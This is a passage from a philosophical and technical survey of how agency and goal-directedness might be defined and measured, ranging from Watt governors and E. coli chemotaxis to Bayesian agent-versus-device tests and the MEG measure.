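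Maxwell Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston responded in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They agree that the free energy principle is a map that scientists use, and deny that they have mistaken it for the territory. In their view, it is a special kind of map because it describes things as if they were maps of their surroundings. This position is consistent and largely answers the charge of confusion. But if the principle only provides a way to describe a thing as modelling its surroundings, it doesn't establish which things really do.

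### Being a model and having one

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests that, to an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its environment, while a brain may *have* a model that it uses to make predictions. Having a model may be necessary for imagining things, considering what might have happened and some kinds of voluntary action. The paper proposes that we are justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made.

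If we disconnect the spindle from the flywheel, the spindle stops, the arms drop and the valve opens fully, so the engine races. Nothing in the governor estimates the engine's speed. If the governor had kept adjusting the valve sensibly for a while, we would have some reason to think it had a model. Perrinet and colleagues' simulated eye, which stored its target's path, would pass a test of this kind. Hutson similarly argues that a system needs richer representations when it must prepare for things it cannot yet sense, whereas the governor is always in contact with the speed it controls.

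This distinction does more than the free energy equations to explain why a brain seems so different from a governor, but it isn't enough to define agency. A weather-forecasting program has an excellent model of the atmosphere and uses it to make testable predictions, but it doesn't act on the atmosphere.

### Particles that infer their own actions

In their 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues also look for agents within the theory by sorting things, which they call particles, into kinds. Inert particles, unlike active ones, have no active states. Some active particles are "strange", meaning that their active states do not directly affect their internal states. The internal states can register an action only through its effects on the senses, so a strange particle looks as if it infers its own actions as well as what is happening around it. Friston and colleagues suggest that such particles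 have an apparent autonomy or agency and may be a suitable description of sentient behaviour.

This fits active inference's account of movement, which does not use copies of motor commands. Strange particles also resemble the action-unaware agents that some researchers have simulated.

But the governor seems to satisfy the condition too. If we treat the arm angle as its internal state and the valve opening as its active state, the standard equations show that the valve affects the arms only by changing the engine's speed. In a perfect governor, the arm angle fixes the valve's position exactly, which leaves nothing to infer. A little play in the linkage, caused by wear, would make that position uncertain. If wear can turn an ordinary governor into a strange one, strangeness is not enough for agency, though it might still be one part of a longer definition.

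### A test for agency in AI systems

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using active inference to identify agency in AI systems. To count as an agent, a system must act on its own beliefs and desires, its actions must follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to explain those actions in terms of its beliefs and desires. They argue that active-inference agents meet all three criteria because the agents' beliefs, preferences and method of choosing are explicit.

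To measure degrees of agency, they use empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. Their example is a simplified version of the rat's T-maze, with cheese as the reward, a shock as the penalty and three possible actions: go left, go right or visit the clue. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated its empowerment at three points:

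| Where the agent is | Actions with different expected results | Empowerment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| At the clue, having seen it | 3 | 1.585 bits | High |
| In one of the arms | 1 | 0 bits | Low |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each is equally likely to lead to the cheese or the shock. They count as different actions once the agent has seen the clue. After the agent enters an arm, it is stuck there, so its actions make no difference.

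Empowerment is a sensible measure of how much control an agent believes it has. But the rows of the table describe the same agent at different moments, and the agent drops to the lowest level by going to get the cheese it wanted. Wilson and colleagues also discuss a version that counts only the actions an agent would choose given its preferences. By that measure, an agent that reliably pursues the cheese always has an empowerment of zero. The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's location, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment starts at its maximum.

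Wilson and colleagues conclude from these levels that, for governance, only physical constraints work on systems with no empowerment, while highly empowered systems need controls that work through their preferences. Applying this literally to the maze would mean changing the method of control twice in a two-move task.

Another weakness of the criteria is that no behaviour could show a system to be irrational. Wilson and colleagues write that "rationality is guaranteed given the agent's generative model", and attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model. A governor with the generative model that Baltieri and colleagues gave it would also meet the criteria. This matters little for the simulated agent, because its programmers specified its beliefs and preferences. Wilson and colleagues did not try the method on any existing AI system. To apply it to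 a trained neural network, someone would first have to establish which of the network's internal states, if any, are beliefs and preferences.

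## A bacterium swimming towards food

Some philosophers and biologists think a bacterium is an agent and a Watt governor is not, because a bacterium that never finds food falls apart, while a governor stays in one piece even if it fails and the engine races or stalls. Their usual example is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long. It swims towards sugars and other nutrients and away from some poisons, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

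### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight run, at about 20 micrometres a second. When one or more of them reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a roughly random direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

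The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so its runs towards food last longer, even though it cannot steer. Suppose that it is in a narrow tube and can swim only up or down the gradient, and that upward runs last 1.5 seconds and downward runs 1 second. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so the cell climbs at about 3.7 micrometres a second on average.

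The cell needs a memory to detect whether the concentration is rising. Experiments in the 1980s showed that it compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before. Its receptors respond to food molecules almost at once, and a slower chemical reaction then resets their sensitivity, so their activity reflects recent change. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell well off course within about ten seconds.

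### The swimmer as a rational agent

We can describe this as a small decision problem. The hidden state is whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient, and the two are equally likely after a tumble. Every second the cell gets a reading, "rising" or "falling", which is right 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for each second of swimming up, -1 for each second of swimming down, and -0.1 for each tumble because of the lost time.

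If p is the probability that the cell is heading up, swimming on for another second has an expected value of 2p − 1. Tumbling first has an expected value of −0.1, since the new direction is as likely to be bad as good. A cell that looks one second ahead should therefore tumble when p is below 0.45. One "falling" reading after a tumble lowers p to 0.3, so the cell should tumble again. A "rising" reading raises p to 0.7, so it should swim on. Real cells tumble at random moments, and the readings only change how often they do so. A modeller can allow for this by assuming noisily rational choice.

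As with the reaching arm, other beliefs and costs fit the same behaviour. If the readings were right 90% of the time and the cost of a tumble were 0.5, the cell should still tumble after exactly the same sequences of readings. A cell with no beliefs would also behave this way if it tumbled whenever it had counted more falls than rises since its last tumble. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde add in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a bacterium has no access to its own movements through space. It receives only a series of concentrations, so only the observer thinks in terms of heading up a gradient.

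*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a more elaborate model by Tschantz and colleagues, in which a simulated bacterium chose between running and tumbling by minimising expected free energy. It tumbled when it expected little benefit from running, learned what tumbling did, and ran again once there was less to learn. Kiverstein and colleagues interpret tumbling as exploration, though in the simpler decision problem tumbling is worthwhile even without a bonus for information. In both models, the modeller decided that the cell prefers rising concentrations.

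### A definition that starts from life

Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition of agency that doesn't need an observer to supply the agent's boundary or goal. They set three requirements for an agent.

The first is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because someone decides to treat them as a unit. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because its own chemistry builds and repairs its membrane.

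An agent must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction:

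dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S)

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and p is a condition that affects how F and G work. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third applies only at certain times, when the agent changes p. The diver changes p by jumping, then falls under gravity, and the bacterium changes it by reversing its filaments.

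Finally, an agent acts according to its own norms. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from within the person but are not actions, because they serve no goal. An agent can also fail to meet a norm, so the law of gravity, which a planet cannot break, is not a norm.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, shows how norms might arise in a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It needs only three reactions:

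- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that joins others to form a membrane. One cycle turns an A and an F into two As, an M and a W, so the network makes more of itself as well as its own container. Suppose the membrane loses ten M molecules a second. If the reactions make only eight, the membrane will eventually fail and the contents will drift apart. Ten a second is therefore a standard the reactions have to meet, and it follows from how the protocell keeps itself going, independently of any observer.

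An agent must meet all three conditions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth serves its norms, but the cat is the one acting. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis may also benefit, but it doesn't control the flow. Of the five cases Barandiaran and colleagues compare, only the bacterium swimming towards food is an agent.

### A thermostat, a robot and a power grid

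The same conditions exclude most machines:

| System | Is it an individual in its own right? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does it have norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, it builds and repairs its own membrane | Yes, it switches between runs and tumbles | Yes, it needs food to keep itself going |
| Thermostat | No, its parts hold together whether or not it works | Arguably, since it switches the heater on and off | No, someone sets the dial |
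| Robot with a programmed reward | No, for the same reason | Yes, it moves itself and other things | No, a programmer chose the reward |

Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This applies to the simulated bacterium too, because its programmers chose its preferences.

A machine that depends on its own success is harder to classify. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) describes the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and brings in reserves to keep the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it let the grid fail, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out of fuel. Its activity and the power supply sustain each other, much like the reactions in the protocell. But its copper wires and silicon chips would survive the blackout,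 and it could start again when the power came back. A starved bacterium cannot restart, because its enzymes and membrane were kept in repair by the activity that has stopped.

Nave concludes that a system's processes must depend on each other, and that the structures guiding those processes must also depend on them, an arrangement known as closure of constraints. A membrane, for example, controls which molecules enter the cell, and the cell uses some of those molecules to rebuild the membrane. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because the planet's water cycle also meets it. Adding the second distinguishes organisms from existing machines more clearly than the original definition did.

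Ordinary *E. coli* may be a less clear case than the table suggests. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent has chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. We could call this a mistake by the cell's own standard, which would support the claim that it has one. But the receptors that cause the mistake work much the same way whether or not the cell benefits. According to a note in *Defining Agency*, a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the system. Taken strictly, that would count against treating much of the chemotaxis of real bacteria as agency. Barandiaran and colleagues recognise the problem and leave open what to say about reflexes.

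### Usual states and good states

The free energy principle seems to offer a simpler source of norms. According to the theory, a lasting system keeps returning to a limited set of states, its attracting set. A fish's set includes being in water, and a person's includes a body temperature of about 37 degrees. States outside the set are improbable and often dangerous, so perhaps what is good for an organism is just what is probable for it. Kiverstein and colleagues develop this idea by treating falling free energy as a sign that an organism is doing well and rising free energy as a sign of a possible threat.

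Nave objects that a pendulum also returns to its most probable state, so by this standard goals would be everywhere. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that pendulums can be described as minimising free energy, but call this "mere active inference". They reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that select actions by their expected free energy. This would separate a bacterium from a pendulum if bacteria select actions in that way. Their evidence is the simulation, which shows that such a method can produce some chemotaxis but doesn't show that living cells use it.

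What usually happens can also differ from what ought to happen. Suppose that a bacterium spends 90% of its life short of sugar and 10% with plenty. The surprise of a shortage is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the surprise of plenty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If more probable states were better, the bacterium should avoid sugar.

A defender can reply that the relevant probabilities might instead describe the cell's internal chemistry, which has to stay within narrow limits while the cell is alive. That avoids the absurd result, but only because the defender has used knowledge of what keeps the cell alive to choose the variables. The norm then comes from self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues say, and the probabilities at best measure how well the cell meets it.

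Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer also object that living things do not just return to the same states, an objection Kiverstein and colleagues discuss at length. Embryos develop, insects undergo metamorphosis, and people learn skills that change what they can do next. An organism's history shapes what it becomes, whereas a system that settles into a steady state eventually stops being affected by where it started. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave likewise criticises the attempt to reduce survival to repeating the same "most likely" pattern of activity.

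Kiverstein and colleagues agree that organisms change in this way, but they deny that the theory rules it out. An agent that explores must accept more free energy for a while, and they expect it to move between patterns of activity without settling in any of them. They add that a model can be a useful idealisation even if real organisms sometimes violate the model's assumptions. They respond similarly to Aguilera and colleagues, who found that the mathematics fits only symmetrical interactions, which conflicts with the asymmetry condition.

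This is a reasonable defence of using the models, but a weaker defence of the claim that they explain norms. Wandering among existing patterns is different from acquiring new ones. A caterpillar has no wings, so its attracting set contains no states of flying well, whereas a butterfly's does. The simulated bacterium switched between running and tumbling, but it never gained another way to move. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the formal models their argument needs have not yet been built.

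### Habits without metabolism

Survival cannot be the source of every norm. A smoker who goes out in the rain for cigarettes is acting, but smoking does nothing to keep the smoker alive. Kiverstein and colleagues explain such cases with what they call sensorimotor autonomy. A habit depends on processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings, which depend on the person repeating it. If the smoker stops for long enough, the habit may die out. The habit's existence is therefore precarious, somewhat like a cell's, so situations can be good or bad for it.

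This matters for robots because engineers find it very hard to build one that produces its own body. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that they could instead build robots that acquire habits. Suppose a cleaning robot follows a certain route each day as long as the habit's strength, a number it stores, is at least 0.5. The strength falls by a fifth every day and rises by 0.2 whenever the robot completes the route. If the strength starts at 1 and the robot keeps to its routine, it stays at 1. If a chair blocks the route for three days, the strength falls to 0.51, and the habit recovers once the chair is gone. After four blocked days the strength is 0.41, which is below the threshold, so the robot never takes that route again.

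A few lines of code would be enough for this, so it is hard to believe that losing the route is bad for the robot. The full definition also requires the robot to change its dealings with its surroundings in ways that protect the habit, for instance by pushing the chair aside when the habit's strength gets low. Kiverstein and colleagues have in mind a network of habits that support each other, and they suggest modelling it as a set of Markov blankets in which the activity of each part keeps others in their usual states. They make this case informally. Someone who thinks that only living things can have a stake in what happens will say that the network just adds more code. Kiverstein and colleagues would answer that a cell's norms are its own because of how the cell is organised, not because of its chemistry.

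### How far ahead a model reaches

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose grading goal-directedness by temporal depth, or how far a system's generative model extends into the past and future. A cup of tea cools towards room temperature, which is its goal in a very thin sense. But its next temperature depends only on the present difference between the tea and the room, and describing it requires no expectations about the future. A person who adds cold milk to avoid burning her tongue has considered what would happen if she didn't. Beni and Friston place evolution with the cooling tea because natural selection works on living organisms and does not compare possible futures.

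They also rank a single cell below animals that plan. Yet Kiverstein and colleagues use bacterial chemotaxis as their example of adaptive active inference, in which a system chooses by the free energy it expects in the future. The two papers therefore classify the same organism differently. In the earlier decision problem, a cell that looked one second ahead swam the same way as a cell that counted rises and falls, so watching a cell swim would not reveal how deep its model is. Applying the measure requires showing that the cell contains a model, not just that a model describes it.

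Even with that evidence, this ranking and the life-based definition would give very different results. The grid's control centre forecasts demand and acts in advance, so it should have more temporal depth than a bacterium, though Nave denies that it has any goals of its own. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of calling something an agent. Temporal depth is more useful for predicting what a system can do, while self-maintenance is more useful for deciding whether anything is at stake for it.

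### Capable machines and elusive measurements

A definition based on self-maintenance can therefore exclude very capable machines. A program that plans a delivery route, detects that a bridge is closed and finds another way isn't an agent if it has no self-sustaining organisation. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, since they set out to define agency rather than intelligence. They also allow for artificial agents, because they hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Still, like Dennett's chess computer, the program is easiest to predict as something that pursues a goal. The definition is more convincing as an account of what makes a goal a system's own than as an account of which systems pursue goals.

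*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) separates the question of how a system starts an action from whether it creates its own boundary. It proposes four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. Its model of self-determination has two levels with different laws. The lower level consists of physical quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints. At the upper level, the system chooses a relation between these quantities, and feedback adjusts them until the relation holds. The sequence of choices follows its own laws, which the lower level's laws do not determine.

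A machine could in principle work like this without repairing itself, so the approach might count as agents some artificial systems that the life-based definition leaves out. But any real machine would need physical memory to store the sequence of choices. If we included that memory in the lower level, the upper level would no longer look so independent. The result seems to depend on where the modeller divides the levels, a sort of choice that a definition of agency was supposed to make unnecessary.

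The asymmetry condition has the same weakness. A bacterium meets it if the modeller treats the direction in which its filaments turn as a condition p, because the bacterium then changes the terms of its interaction. If the modeller treats the direction as part of the state S, there are only two systems affecting each other, and the bacterium does not meet the condition. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often a matter of choice. Ideally, they want a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to a set of unlabelled variables to find the agent, its boundary and its norms, and they say that theirs does not yet make this possible.

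*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) attempts part of this task. Biehl looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Suppose a certain membrane and a certain set of enzymes each occur in one in a thousand drops of pond water. If they were independent, they would occur together in one drop in a million. If they nearly always occur together, each makes the other almost a thousand times more probable, which suggests they belong to one thing. A full test has to compare every way of dividing the pattern into parts, which is infeasible for large systems without considerable approximation. Soap bubbles also pass this test, so Biehl adds formal definitions of action and perception, but does not define pursuing a goal.

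## Telling an agent from a mere device by its behaviour

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that could find the agents in a set of unlabelled variables. It is easier to start with a system whose inputs and outputs are already identified and ask whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system that follows a fixed rule a device. They use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's movements, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

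### A triangle and four balloons

The test case is a triangle on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). At each step the triangle tries to move up, down, left or right.

If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations, and the observer has to learn the rule for each one separately. If the triangle has made a certain move on k of its n previous visits to a situation, the observer expects that move next time with probability (k + 1) / (n + 4). A device that always makes the same move in a given situation therefore becomes predictable there after a few visits.

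If the triangle is an agent, it wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path to it. The observer also learns how often it makes mistakes. After seeing m best moves out of n, the observer expects another best move with probability (m + 1) / (n + 2). In this model, unlike the Boltzmann model, a disastrous mistake is as likely as a slight one.

The observer gives the two explanations equal prior probability and considers no others. Bayes' rule then gives:

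P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The probability of any one long path is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative logarithm. Lower numbers are better, and a number lower by 1 means the path is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Below 10⁻⁸ |
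| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable if the triangle is an agent, so the probability that it is an agent is 940/941, or 0.999. The circling triangle is repeatedly in the same few situations, so a rule soon predicts its movements well, while someone who wanted a balloon would have to make constant mistakes to move this way.

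When the triangle moves at random, it counts as a probable device only because the device model fits random moves slightly better than the agent model does, and the observer has no third option. A model that gave every move a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either explanation.

An agent doesn't have to be efficient. On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent explanation still scored better (72.04 against 83.53, where lower is better), because a triangle following a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there at all.

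An agent can also be recognised when it changes its goal, provided that the model allows for this. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon but went to the green one instead. The device explanation scored 64.49 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.14 (lower is better), so the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the modelled agent change its goal, as Baker and colleagues had done with their moving dots. For the same path, the agent's score improved to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

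### What the modeller puts into the comparison

A shorter path shows how much depends on the modeller. Suppose the triangle is already moving right along a corridor and takes ten more steps that way, with an empty square in front of it each time. This brings it closer to the red balloon and takes it further from the other three. For a device, the probability of these steps is ¼ × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which comes to 0.0035. For an agent it is ¼, the chance that it wants the red balloon, times 1/11, or 0.023. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.87. Other choices give very different answers for the same ten steps:

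| What the modeller assumes | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| The original goals, devices and prior | 0.87 |
| 100 possible goals, of which only the red balloon fits | 0.21 |
| The red balloon is not on the list of goals | 0.0004 |
| Only two possible devices: one repeats its last move, the other reverses it | 0.04 |
| A prior probability of 0.1 for an agent | 0.42 |

A longer path can overcome an unfavourable prior, but only if the triangle's goal is on the list of possible goals. If it isn't, the triangle looks more like a device the longer it walks towards that goal. The opposite happened with the robot in the corridor, which had to assume that the woman wanted something and so remained confident of the wrong goal.

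Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because it depends on what the observer knows. They also consider a more general prior, under which the devices are all possible computer programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. One of these programs contains a planner and the goal of reaching the red balloon, so every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a limit set by the length of the planner, however long we watch. If the prior also penalises slow programs, nearly everything may instead look like an agent, because the penalty applies to a device's computing time but not to the planning in the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, but it is hard to see what would make one penalty the right one.

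The approach handles some difficult cases sensibly. A thermostat is on the borderline because the rule "if it is cold, turn on the heat" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, but describing it as trying to win is simple. On this view, a purely reactive system can still be an agent.

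### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, who give this example, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

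They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can change either the ice or the usual place of the cheese:

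| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Someone who saw only the first row could not tell the mouse from a clockwork toy that always turns right. In the other rows the two behave differently, as long as the mouse has enough trials to learn about each change.

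To turn this into a general procedure, Kenton and colleagues describe the system with two kinds of variable. The ordinary ones are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a matching mechanism, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is. The experimenter then works through these steps:

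1. Hold every variable fixed except two, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeating this for every pair gives a causal graph. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from the ice and the cheese's location to the policy.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, because position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so there is nothing to disconnect there, and the response to the cheese's location remains.
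3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice can achieve. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop responding to the cheese's location too.
4. If a response passes both tests, label the variable that adapts a decision and the variable it adapts to a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Two of them are that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions adapt in the way the tests detect. The theorem therefore shows how to locate agents in a system where only agents behave like agents. This is useful, but it does not prove that everything that passes the tests is an agent. The procedure also fails when two agents want exactly the same thing. In the cooperative game where a robot helps a person whose reward it shares, the procedure counts the two as a single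 agent.

A thermostat fails the test, as Levine's example of the air conditioner suggested. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about a program trained by reinforcement learning, which generally stops adapting when its training ends. A program that could discover while running that the effects of its actions had changed might pass without more training. A single *E. coli* would probably fail if its motor began to turn the wrong way, although later generations might evolve to tumble at different times. The test therefore gives little support to the view that the bacterium is an agent and the thermostat isn't.

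The procedure also assumes that somebody has chosen the variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out the readings instead, it becomes the utility. Each answer makes some sense, because somebody did design the thermometer to give correct readings, but the labels are hardly evidence that thermometers make decisions.

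### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables can be arbitrary too. When they describe essentially the same mouse without labelling anything a mechanism, the earlier procedure no longer finds an agent. They also want a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

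Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. There is no ice. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. In this case, these policies all follow the Boltzmann rule with different values of β. For a single decision with n options, the score is

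MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln (1/n)]

where π_β(a) is the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives to the action a, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two options.

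Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident.

The measure's result for Dennett's lectern is only partly satisfying. If staying put is the only thing the lectern can do, its score is zero, since there is nothing to predict. But if a modeller lists "stay" and "leave" as its options and gives it a utility for staying, it gets the highest possible score. To avoid this, the modeller has to know already that a lectern can't leave.

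One of their experiments used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four, and worked out the best policy for each size. They scored each policy against the reward it was designed for, then searched for whichever reward gave it the highest score:

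| Squares in the goal | Score for the intended reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

These policies were all optimal for their rewards, yet the first score fell by about half as the goal grew, apart from a slight rise at the end. Doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well. The second score stayed high because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to want only those. An observer who trusted the highest score would therefore conclude that the player wanted something narrower than it had been designed to want. The second column gives only a lower limit, because the search can get stuck. For the smallest goal, it did not find a reward that scored as high as the intended one.

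MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that it depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. For example, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, while a system that pursues something nobody thought of measuring may score close to zero. The score also covers only the conditions in which the system was observed, so they suggest combining it with experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues.

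### Does agency depend on the observer?

Each of these methods needs an observer to make choices first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no method could avoid this. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, divide it into four conditions, and argue that each depends on an arbitrary choice:

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick to feel the way can count the stick as part of the body or part of the surroundings.
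- **Being the source of action.** This depends on which causal variables are in the model, as the thermometer example shows.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one that wants exactly 20 degrees.
- **Adapting to the situation.** A fixed rule that turns readings into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

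They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They argue informally and leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof for later work.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that we always have to choose a frame of reference, but not that the choice is arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but it is a matter of fact once we have chosen one, and there are exact rules for converting between frames. Nobody has found such rules for agency. Still, the three descriptions of the thermometer are compatible, and some frames give much better predictions than others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. That would bring us back to Dennett's position that we are free to choose a stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact.

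Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that the same behaviour fits many goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and all of these predict the same run. An experimenter can tell any two of them apart, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. This limits how exactly we can know what the mouse wants, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the mouse wants anything, since every goal on the list explains the run better than chance does.

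Their other examples are less convincing. They suggest that, by MacDermott and colleagues' definition, a mouse in a maze without cheese would count as pursuing cheese whatever it did, though they acknowledge in a note that its score would be zero. They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. But a quantity that is very hard to calculate need not depend on who calculates it.

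### A necessary condition inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because it would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. That is a reason to hope that the idea is wrong, not an argument that it is. Their positive proposal is to classify systems by how they turn an input I into an output R:

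- Class I systems react at once and have no memory. They may amplify the input or add noise, but do not otherwise transform it: R = αI + noise.
- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule T, and can have a memory: R = T[I] + noise.
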